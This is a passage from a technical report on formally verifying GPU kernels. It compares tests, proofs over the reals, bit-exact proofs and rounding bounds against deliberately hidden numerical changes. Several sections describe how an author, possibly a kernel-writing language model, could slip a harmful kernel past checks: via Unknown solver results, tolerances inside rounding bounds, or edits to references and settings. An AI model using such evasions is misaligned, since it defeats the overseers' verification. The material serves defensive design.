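One word in these declarations can change the verdict. `vk.empty` declares a tensor with unknown contents, and `vk.zeros` declares one full of zeros. If the instance for the Triton-distributed reduction declared its uninitialized output cell with `vk.zeros`, the formula would no longer contain the bug. Omitting an output can also hide a bug. The FlagGems normalization kernel with the wrong sign uses a wrong variance to update its running statistics, so an instance that listed only the normalized tensor as an output would probably miss the error. If a kernel takes integer indices as inputs,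 a proof covers only the index values that somebody checked.

Recording the launch configuration from a real run, as Vu and Tan do, avoids some of these mistakes, but someone still has to check that the tensors and outputs are the right ones.

### From source code to formulas

Volta and RACER read PTX, so their checks cover any changes NVIDIA's compiler made to the CUDA code, such as a dropped loop iteration. Methods that read CUDA source, such as VerCors and the Lean pipeline by Browne and colleagues, also depend on the compiler being correct. The Lean pipeline parses CUDA with clang, but developers usually compile it with NVIDIA's nvcc, so its results also depend on clang and nvcc interpreting the source in the same way.

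Browne and colleagues translate both PyTorch and CUDA with ordinary programs instead of a language model. These programs give the same output every time and can stop with an error on an unsupported operation. An engineer can inspect and fix such a program once, but would have to inspect a model's translation of every new kernel. However, a mistake in the program would affect every kernel that contains the same pattern. Lean proofs guard against such mistakes on the PyTorch side but not on the CUDA side, where Browne and colleagues say they trust the translation.

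They suggest reducing that trust by writing an executable definition of the program's meaning in Lean and comparing its results with the real program's on many inputs, an approach modelled on work that Amazon's cloud division has described. The same test would suit a PTX checker. After symbolic execution, a developer could put random numbers into the formulas and compare the results with the kernel's output on a GPU. RACER already replays its witnesses on a GPU, but that tests only the verdict that two kernels differ.

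### What a PTX instruction means

NVIDIA describes PTX in prose, which every checker's developers have to turn into code. If a checker ignored the modifier `.sat`, which limits a result to the range from 0 to 1, it would report that a kernel that cuts off large values is equivalent to a reference that keeps them. Volta handles this modifier with a minimum and a maximum, but a reader of the verdict has to trust that it does so correctly for every instruction.

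Shitrit and Pai, in *Generating Test Suites for GPU Instruction Sets through Mutation and Equivalence Checking*, wrote a formal description of more than 4,000 arithmetic and logic instructions, from which they generate C programs. The instruction `add.rm.ftz.sat.f32`, for example, works in four steps:

1. Replace subnormal inputs with 0.
2. Add the inputs and round down.
3. Limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.
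4. Replace a subnormal result with 0.

The CUDA compiler once had a bug in flush-to-zero addition that omitted the first step, replacing subnormal inputs with zero. Adding two inputs of $0.75 \times 2^{-126}$, both subnormal, exposes the bug because the correct result is 0 and the faulty one is $1.5 \times 2^{-126}$. Random inputs would almost never have this form.

To find such inputs automatically, Shitrit and Pai change one detail of an instruction's C program and use CBMC, a checker for C programs, to determine whether the two versions differ. If they do, CBMC returns an input on which their results differ, and that input becomes a new test. Shitrit and Pai generated 2,405 altered versions of 12 floating-point instructions. An existing test suite, which combines special values with random ones from each range of numbers, ruled out 1,799, including some that failed to compile or run. CBMC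 proved 363 of the others equivalent to the original, and its new inputs ruled out 84 more. The remaining 159 included 107 versions of the square root, for which CBMC's own definition is ambiguous on subnormal numbers.

A developer can run these tests on a real GPU, which checks the formal description, the assembler and the chip together. The tests cover single instructions whose results depend only on their inputs, not barriers or the order in which one thread's writes become visible to other threads.

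### What one thread can see of another's writes

In PTX, one thread's writes may reach other threads out of order. If thread 0 writes a result and then sets a flag, thread 1 may see the flag and still read the old result unless the threads synchronize. Daniel Lustig, Sameer Sahasrabuddhe and Olivier Giroux published a formal analysis of PTX's memory-ordering rules in 2019. VeriCUDA, a 2026 project in the proof assistant Rocq, supports reasoning about similar rules for a small Rust-like GPU language.

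Volta's proofs use a simpler model, in which every write is visible at once. This is reasonable because Volta rejects kernels with data races, and a thread in a race-free kernel normally can't observe memory reordering. The argument depends on barriers making all earlier writes visible, and Volta treats a tensor-core multiplication as a barrier for its warp. If the hardware made the threads wait at that instruction without also ordering their memory accesses, Volta could miss a race. A proof that connects Volta's model to the formal PTX rules would settle the question.

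RACER's rules for atomic updates and asynchronous copies need more trust, because Vu and Tan give no theorem for them.

### Recognizing math functions

If one of RACER's templates for compiled math functions matched the wrong code, it would hide an error in every kernel that uses that code. RACER's strict matching rules make this unlikely.

A developer could remove most of the remaining doubt about a function of one float32 number by testing every input. There are only about 4.3 billion float32 values, so a GPU can run the compiled logarithm routine on all of them, and the developer can compare the results with high-precision logarithms. This would also measure the routine's largest error on that GPU, which is needed to bound the error of the whole kernel. Exhaustive testing wouldn't work for functions of two float32 numbers, such as powers, because they have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible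 inputs.

### The checker and its solver

Driscoll and colleagues used Agda only for the confluence lemma. They proved the remaining theorems on paper, and the small mistakes in two of those proofs don't let Volta accept a wrong kernel. No proof covers the Rust program, where an error in the stored intermediate results could affect many output cells.

A second solver provides some protection. Z3 agreed with Volta on the benchmarks without exponentials but failed on FlashAttention, so nothing independent confirms Volta's handling of softmax.

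RACER substitutes exact numbers only when SymPy fails to simplify a difference to 0, so a wrong simplification to 0 would go unnoticed. Running the same substitution on the cells whose difference does simplify to 0 would catch most such errors with little extra computation.

Proofs in Lean need less trust because a small program, Lean's kernel, checks every step. Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a theorem. Browne and colleagues accept a proof only if it uses nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so a language model can't finish a proof by assuming what it has to show. They still trust the solver cvc5 when it settles a question. A trusted answer would normally be listed as an extra axiom, so the axiom check presumably applies only to the steps proved in Lean itself. Lean-SMT, a tool they mention but do not use, turns a solver's answer into a proof that Lean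 can check.

### NVIDIA's assembler and the chip

The assembler ptxas chooses registers, reorders instructions and replaces some PTX instructions with several machine instructions. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of ptxas and documents the machine instructions only briefly. No published tool seems to prove that the output of ptxas matches its input, as Alive2 does for LLVM.

Even a correct ptxas may change the last digits of a result, because NVIDIA's PTX manual lets it fuse a multiplication and an addition if neither specifies a rounding mode. The PTX of the rotary-embedding kernel contains such instructions. Fusing them doesn't affect a proof over the reals, but a proof of exact bits at the PTX level would have to cover both the fused and unfused versions.

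Testing is the main protection here. A developer can assemble the same PTX with and without optimization and compare the outputs. Ordinary differential testing is also useful after a proof, if it runs the machine code that will ship at the shapes used in production. The shapes matter because a fault may appear only at some of them, as the compiler fault at Anthropic did for certain batch sizes.

The last thing to trust is the chip. Chip makers have proved arithmetic circuits correct since a division bug in Intel's Pentium processor in the 1990s. *Formal Verification on Deep Learning Instructions of GPU*, by Wang and Zhu, describes AMD's proofs for seven deep-learning instructions, each of which performs several multiplications and additions. The proofs show that the hardware design gives the same result as a C program for every allowed input.

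Their example instruction computes $A_1B_1 + A_2B_2 + C$, with float16 factors and a float32 $C$. The verification tool can't prove the two versions equal in one step, so an engineer divides the problem:

1. Treat inputs with NaN or infinity separately.
2. Prove that the products agree, then assume this in the rest of the proof.
3. Do the same for the sum.
4. Split the proof for the sum into 22 cases by the difference between the exponents in the two versions. The tool solves all but one.
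5. Split the last case by which of the three terms has the largest exponent.

The proof for the real floating-point instruction took 82 minutes on 30 threads, and the six integer instructions took between one minute and an hour each. Simulating an instruction had taken several hours and covered very few cases.

These proofs are bit-exact, so the C program precisely describes how the instruction rounds. Users of NVIDIA's tensor cores lack such a description, so Shi had to infer their rounding from measurements. However, the C program must still be trusted, the results are for AMD's chips, and a proof about a design doesn't cover a defective chip.

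### Tying the proof to the binary

A verdict applies to one PTX file. Vu and Tan compiled their kernels with nvcc 12.4 and Triton 3.2.0, so someone who compiles the same source with other versions may run PTX that RACER has not checked.

Fast-math compiler flags can change a kernel's rounding considerably, but a checker that works over the reals usually gives the same verdict with or without them. The verdict therefore doesn't rule out rounding differences caused by a change of flags, so the flags should be recorded with the proof.

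That record can use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. In practice, a changed file has a different hash. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Compile the source with fixed tool versions and flags, and save the PTX.
2. Run the checker on that PTX file.
3. Assemble the same file into machine code for each type of GPU in use.
4. Store the verdict with the hashes of the PTX, the reference, the declarations and the machine code, and with the versions of all tools.
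5. Before loading a kernel, compare its hash with the record.

If the team doesn't ship machine code, the driver assembles the PTX on the user's machine, and a driver update can change what runs. Triton normally compiles a kernel on the user's machine when a program first calls it, so to ship machine code the team would have to save the compiled result.

A hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not where it came from. To check its origin, a second person can repeat the build and see whether it produces the same bytes. Making a build reproducible in this way may require removing details such as file paths. The comparison would expose a swapped or altered binary, but not a bug in ptxas, because the bug would affect both builds.

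Most of the published checks took seconds or minutes, fast enough to repeat after every change to the source, tools, flags or launch configuration. The launching program can also fall back to the reference when a configuration has no recorded proof.

### What the reviewer still reads

A reviewer who receives a kernel with a proof does not have to follow its threads, barriers and address calculations, but still has to read:

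- the reference,
- the declared inputs, outputs and initial memory contents,
- the launch configurations, to compare them with those in production,
- any optional assumptions, such as Dirigo's rule that two forms of GELU are equal,
- the number formats in the kernel, since Volta and RACER ignore rounding.

With a deductive verifier, the contract takes the place of the declarations. The reviewer can skip the loop invariants because the verifier checks them.

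How much reading this saves depends on the kernel. Driscoll and colleagues give the length of both programs in PTX, which is only a rough guide to the length of the source code:

| Kernel | Lines in the reference | Lines in the optimized kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Array sum, fourth version | 76 | 75 |
| Boehm's matrix product, last version | 185 | 307 |
| TileLang's matrix product, largest tile | 632 | 842 |
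| Convolution by a language model | 463 | 1,312 |
| FlashAttention-2 on tensor cores | 477 | 2,048 |

For short kernels, the proof doesn't reduce how much a person has to read. Vu and Tan print the two rotary-embedding kernels in about 20 lines and the instance that checks them in 28. The proof helps more with FlashAttention-2, because the reference is less than a quarter as long as the optimized kernel and has no synchronization to reason about.

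A reviewer saves more reading when several kernels share a reference. Driscoll and colleagues checked three versions of FlashAttention against the same attention kernel, so a reviewer who had approved that kernel for the first version would not need to read it again for the other two.

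## Which deliberate numerical changes a check would expose

Most kernel bugs are accidental, but someone who alters a kernel on purpose may know the test's inputs and tolerance and design the change to pass. The share of accidental bugs that a test catches is therefore a poor guide to the share of deliberate changes it would catch. A sound checker can't prove a statement that a change has made false, whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

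### Provable visibility

A change is provably visible to a check if it falsifies the statement the check proves. RACER proves roughly that, for one launch configuration and all real-number inputs, every declared output cell of the kernel equals the same cell of the reference, and that the kernel has no data race or invalid memory access. If a changed kernel violates this, RACER may return a witness or Unknown, refuse to run the kernel, or run out of time. Visibility guarantees only that the proof fails, so a person may still have to find out why.

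A check can miss a change that leaves the statement being proved true, as when a kernel adds in bfloat16 instead of float32 and the statement is about real numbers. It can also miss a change to something in the trusted base, such as the reference or the compiler. A change that the check exposes may be harmless. For example, a bit-exact proof fails if a kernel returns $-0$ instead of $+0$.

A differential test exposes a change only if some tested input produces an error above the tolerance, and drawing more inputs from the same distribution may not help. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from KernelBench, whose official inputs often lie between 0 and 1. Deleting a ReLU has no effect on such inputs, because none is negative. Leaving out the step in softmax that subtracts the largest input has no visible effect either, because $e^x$ can't overflow for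 $x < 1$.

A proof of equivalence over the reals would catch a deleted ReLU, because $x$ and $\max(x, 0)$ differ at $x = -1$. The proof would still succeed if softmax no longer subtracted the maximum input, because softmax is the same function over the reals without that step. A bit-exact proof would fail after that change, and so would a proof of a rounding bound for large inputs.

Random testing modulo a prime, as in Mirage, limits the probability of missing a difference between any two programs in the class it covers. The limit holds even if someone who knows the method wrote one of the programs, as long as the checker draws its random numbers after receiving that program.

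### A variance that is off by 2ε

FlagGems, the library of Triton operators, contains an accidental bug that shows how little a harmful change needs to look like one. Instance normalization shifts and scales each channel of each image to mean 0 and variance 1. It multiplies by $s = 1/\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $v$ is the channel's variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The kernel stores $s$ and later recovers the variance from it, to update a running average that the model can use after training. The correct and the actual formula are

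$$\frac{1}{s^2} - \epsilon = v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{s^2} + \epsilon = v + 2\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the recovered variance is too large by $2 \times 10^{-5}$. KernelBench's check allows an absolute error of 0.01, 500 times larger, so it would miss the mistake on every input. PyTorch's default float32 tolerance is stricter, at about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for a variance near 1. But each update usually moves the running average only a tenth of the way towards the new variance, so after one update the error is $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and the check still passes. After ten updates in a row, the error would be $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and the check would fail.

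A symbolic checker subtracts one formula from the other and gets $2\epsilon$ times the weight of the update, which isn't zero. The comparison uses no tolerance, so the checker would still find a difference if $\epsilon$ were $10^{-30}$. This is probably the one bug that RACER exposed by simplification alone, since Vu and Tan describe that bug as a constant bias in FlagGems' update of running statistics.

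Vu and Tan argue that such an error can compound over millions of training steps and cause training to fail. They don't demonstrate this. Here the bias levels off once the running average is $2\epsilon$ too high. For a channel with variance 1, that changes the normalized values by about one part in 100,000. The effect is much larger for a nearly constant channel. If $v = 10^{-5}$, a model that uses the running average divides by $\sqrt{4 \times 10^{-5}}$ instead of $\sqrt{2 \times 10^{-5}}$, and its outputs are 29 percent too small. Random test tensors rarely contain such channels.

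### Changes against checks

The table compares broad kinds of change with four checks. "Rounding bound" means a proof that the computed result stays close to the exact value of the kernel's own formula. Tools like FPTaylor aim to provide such proofs. The user decides how large a bound is acceptable.

| Change | Differential test | Equivalence over the reals | Bit-exact proof | Rounding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
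| Wrong formula | If the error exceeds the tolerance on a tested input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fault at rare input values | Only if a test contains such a value | Yes, except for NaN, infinity, $-0$ and overflow | Yes | Only if it causes overflow |
| Fault at some shapes | Only at tested shapes | Only at checked shapes | At sizes the contract allows | Only at analysed sizes |
| Lower precision | If the error exceeds the tolerance | No | Yes, if any output bit changes | If the bound becomes too large |
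| Another order of operations | If the error exceeds the tolerance | No | Yes, even if harmless | If the bound becomes too large |
| Approximate math function | If the error exceeds the tolerance | Depends on the checker's rules | Yes | If the analysis includes the function's error |
| Stray memory writes | Only if the test inspects nearby memory | Yes, in the blocks the checker runs | Only with a separate safety proof | No |
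| Code outside the kernel | Only if the test runs that code | Mostly no | No | No |

#### Wrong formulas and rare values

A test with an absolute tolerance can miss a wrong formula when the outputs are small, even if the relative error is large. In one KernelBench problem, softmax spreads a total of 1 over 393,216 elements, so the average output is $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times larger, so a kernel that returns only zeros would pass, as Du and colleagues point out. Even with 64 elements, an output that is 39 percent wrong can pass.

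A rounding bound can't expose a wrong formula. The faulty normalization kernel computes $v + 2\epsilon$ accurately, so its rounding error is small even though $v + 2\epsilon$ is the wrong value to compute.

A solver can find a single faulty value, such as the threshold in attorch's hardshrink. But a kernel that gives wrong results only on NaN, infinity or negative zero passes a check over the reals, and rejecting it requires a bit-exact proof like those by Browne and colleagues.

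#### Shapes and blocks

KernelBench's official shapes are usually multiples of the block size, so the code that handles a leftover partial block usually doesn't run. Similarly, a RACER proof covers only its own launch configuration, and a Volta proof covers only the first thread block of a single launch. Deductive proofs, including those by Browne and colleagues, work from contracts and cover every size that the preconditions allow, so someone has to check that these include the sizes used in production.

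#### Precision, order and approximate functions

Lower precision isn't a change in Volta's model, which ignores conversions between number formats, and Biberstein and colleagues put precision errors outside Dirigo's scope.

Tests don't reliably catch deliberate numerical changes. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 positive products in float16 with a balanced tree, and nothing overflows or underflows. Each product goes through 13 roundings, so the relative error is at most 0.64 percent. KernelBench allows a relative error of 1 percent plus an absolute error of 0.01, so its test can't reject this kernel.

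Reordering a sum is invisible over the reals too, but it can change the rounding bound considerably.

For math functions, the result of a check over the reals depends on which routines the checker treats as the same function. If it replaces both an exponential routine and a faster, less accurate one with $e^x$, it does not detect a swap between them. A bit-exact proof fails on that swap.

#### Memory and surrounding code

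A stray write may land in spare memory next to a tensor, where comparing numbers can't detect it. RACER and Volta check the address of each write they execute, but a Lean proof about the outputs doesn't cover memory safety.

Code outside the kernel can make a test or a proof irrelevant. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a released program that defines a custom CUDA kernel, but its published entry point calls only ordinary PyTorch layers. A test through this entry point therefore only compares PyTorch with itself. Tests that called the custom code directly found a shape error in an implementation that the passing tests had never run.

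Proofs, by contrast, cover the kernel but usually not the CPU code that chooses which kernel to launch and with which arguments. Dirigo covers part of this code, because it records the program's operators and kernel launches before it compares anything. No check in the table covers a compromised toolchain. Ken Thompson explained in 1984 that a compiler can insert behaviour that appears nowhere in the source code.

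### Experiments with planted faults

No published study seems to have planted deliberately harmful changes in GPU kernels and measured how many a formal checker exposes. The closest experiments use artificial faults that are not deliberately hidden, and they mostly evaluate tests rather than formal checkers.

Du and colleagues ran the largest of these. They wrote correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and applied 124 mechanical rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a barrier, to produce 10,303 altered versions. They removed versions that didn't compile, duplicated others or changed nothing. For each remaining version, they searched for an input that exposes the fault, and they found one for 7,384. An input counted only if the correct kernel passed on it. KernelBench's official test, which uses five random inputs per problem, missed 1,248 of those 7,384 faults,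 or 16.9 percent.

| Kind of fault | Faults | Missed by the official test | Statement that such a fault would usually break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a swapped operator | 3,349 | 8.7% | Equality over the reals |
| Indexing, such as swapped axes | 749 | 14.4% | Equality over the reals |
| Semantic, such as different tie-breaking | 858 | 14.9% | Equality over the reals |
| Boundary, such as a missing bounds check | 1,735 | 22.9% | Memory safety, or equality at an uneven shape |
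| Synchronization, such as a missing barrier | 400 | 27.8% | Absence of data races |
| Precision, such as adding in float16 | 271 | 78.6% | Bit-exact equality or a rounding bound |

The last column is an inference from what the checkers model, because Du and colleagues didn't run any of them. By these figures, about 213 of the 1,248 missed faults concern precision. The rest, about five sixths, fall into families that an exact-arithmetic checker with race and memory checks should be able to expose, if it accepts the kernel and is run on the right shapes.

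Better tests detect more faults. KernelBench-Verified, a hardened version of the benchmark, rescales the inputs in four ways and uses a tighter tolerance, which raised detection by 8.5 percentage points. The tolerance accounted for 4.5 of those points. With only two inputs per problem, chosen for their ability to expose the known faults, detection reached 98.0 percent. When Du and colleagues chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, detection was 94.8 percent. But both halves come from the same 124 rules. A change that somebody designs with the test in mind would not come from those rules, so the 94.8 percent doesn't estimate how often the tests would detect deliberate changes.

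Harsher inputs are also of limited use, because they increase legitimate rounding differences. For a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, scaling the inputs by 300 made a correct kernel exceed the official tolerance. A fuzzer that Du and colleagues rebuilt from a published description rejected correct kernels 107 times.

Li, Song and colleagues studied 838 released CUDA implementations and 1,646 planted faults. Of the released implementations, 548 passed a test on five random inputs. A larger set of tests then found float32 failures in 136 of those 548. Another 362 failed only with float16 or bfloat16 inputs, mostly because the code rejected them, and usually nobody had promised support for them. Counting those as bugs would more than triple the total. Whether a failure matters depends on what the kernel is supposed to support, so those requirements have to be written down before the check.

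Formal checkers have been tested on much smaller sets of faults, such as LARK's 42 faulty kernels and TrainVerify's 14 faulty training plans. The checkers rejected every faulty example, but their developers chose the faults, and nobody tried to create one that the checkers would miss.

### Which checks to combine

A wrong formula breaks equivalence over the reals, while lower precision or a bad order of additions increases the rounding bound $B$, so each check covers the other's largest gap. The normalization bug shows why the equality has to be exact. A single test that allowed a total error of $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$, the float32 bound for adding 4,096 terms of one sign in a loop, would accept a bias of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The combined proof rejects it because the equality fails regardless of $B$.

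A deliberate change can still go undetected if its effect stays within $B$. Someone who controls the number format and the order of additions can partly influence which way results round, so the errors may not average out. If this matters, $B$ must be small compared with the differences that would affect the model. If it isn't, only a bit-exact proof helps, and that is practical mainly for elementwise kernels.

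For a defender, this suggests the following set of checks:

- a proof that the kernel has no races or invalid memory accesses, for every thread block;
- a proof of equivalence over the reals at each launch configuration used in production;
- a list of the number formats and math functions in the compiled kernel, with a rounding bound where one is available;
- a differential test of the complete program on the production GPU, including NaN, infinity, very large values and nearly constant rows;
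- a comparison of the deployed files with the ones that were checked.

The differential test is still needed because it is the only one of these checks that runs the assembler's output and the surrounding code. The list of formats is the easiest to forget. Volta ignores conversions to shorter formats, but each one is an explicit PTX instruction, so a simple program can report them all. Fast versions of math functions are harder to spot after compilation, but a tool that recognizes the routines could list them too.

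### Unknown, refused and out of time

A checker gives a guarantee against deliberate changes only if the system accepts no kernel without a proof. If a team also accepts kernels for which RACER returns Unknown, someone could get a harmful kernel accepted by writing it so that the solver can't settle its formula. Harmful kernels could also get through if the team accepts those that contain an unsupported instruction or on which the checker runs out of time. For example, Volta can't prove or refute the kernel with the normalization bug because it doesn't support square roots.

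Passing at a few output cells is not enough to rule out a deliberate fault, which could affect very few cells. Dirigo exposed nearly all of the wrong computations at the first cell it checked, which is good evidence that checking a few cells catches accidental bugs. But language models made those mistakes without trying to hide them. For deliberate faults, only Dirigo's proofs over all cells should count.

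At present coverage, this rule would leave a large number of unproved kernels to review. For RACER, it would leave 710 of the 2,408 library kernels, or 29 percent. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person almost 18 weeks. If one library kernel in a thousand had been deliberately altered, the 710 would include at most two or three of them, so fewer than one review in 200 would find one. Reviewers who find nothing hundreds of times in a row tend to stop looking carefully.

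The undecided group is larger for programs written by language models. Dirigo neither proved nor refuted 4,742 of its 6,988 programs, or 68 percent. Accepting the programs that passed at five or more cells would reduce the undecided group to 3,047, but would introduce the gap just described.

Most unproved kernels don't need a review, because the program can run a trusted reference until somebody has a reason to want the faster kernel. Refusing an unproved kernel then makes the program slower but takes up nobody's time. Only kernels for the few dozen operators that dominate a model's computation justify an hour of review or the engineering needed to support another instruction.

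A language model that writes the kernels can also deal with many of the rejections. In the bit-exact experiment by Browne and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 needed 102 rounds to get 22 of 30 kernels through both proofs, and the other model needed 131 rounds for 11. The two campaigns took about 9 and 14 hours, and all the checking ran on one workstation without a GPU. Having the model handle rejections works only if it can't change the reference, the declarations or the checker's settings.

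### Who may approve an approximation

Some useful kernels compute a different function from the one they replace, such as the tanh form of GELU. Dirigo's optional axioms let its user accept such a substitution, and each axiom applies wherever the two functions appear in a comparison.

The person or model that wrote a kernel shouldn't be able to switch on a rule that permits an approximation in it, because the author would then decide what counts as a fault. The person responsible for the reference should decide, since an approved approximation in effect changes the intended computation. That person would need to know which function is replaced, on what range of inputs, and by how much the results can differ.

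Changing the reference is often cleaner than adding a rule to the proof. If a model is meant to use the tanh approximation, its owner can write it into the reference as one line that a reviewer can read. A different kernel that swaps in the tanh form still fails if its reference does not use it.

The same separation should apply to tolerances, preconditions and lists of outputs, because changing any of them can turn a failure into a pass. Browne and colleagues warn against trusting certificates too much. A team that sees "verified" beside a kernel may forget that the proof assumed certain array sizes, or that both programs used the same exponential function.

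### Would strict checks block useful optimizations?

Driscoll and colleagues make this objection to floating-point proofs, and they are right about bit-exact proofs of sums and matrix products. The objection is much weaker against proofs over the reals, which have been used to verify FlashAttention and tensor-core kernels.

They also object to rounding bounds, arguing that the worst-case errors of reordered tensor programs are huge for contrived inputs and give no useful insight. This is often fair in ordinary engineering, where a developer who wants to know how a kernel behaves on typical data learns little from an input with extreme cancellation. But someone who alters a kernel on purpose may also be able to choose its inputs, so contrived inputs could occur in practice. If the bound is too large to be useful, the defender can restrict the input range, do the additions in a more precise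 format, or accept that precision remains unchecked.

The main drawback of a strict rule is that it holds up kernels the checkers can't analyse. Unsupported instructions caused more than half of Volta's misses on Vu and Tan's bugs. Developers usually write a faster kernel to use new instructions, so the rule delays some of the optimizations they want most. Teams will ask for exceptions, and refusing all of them would probably lead people to bypass the check. An exception can work if a second person reads the kernel, the approval covers only one file and one launch configuration, and the team checks the kernel again once the checker supports the missing instruction.
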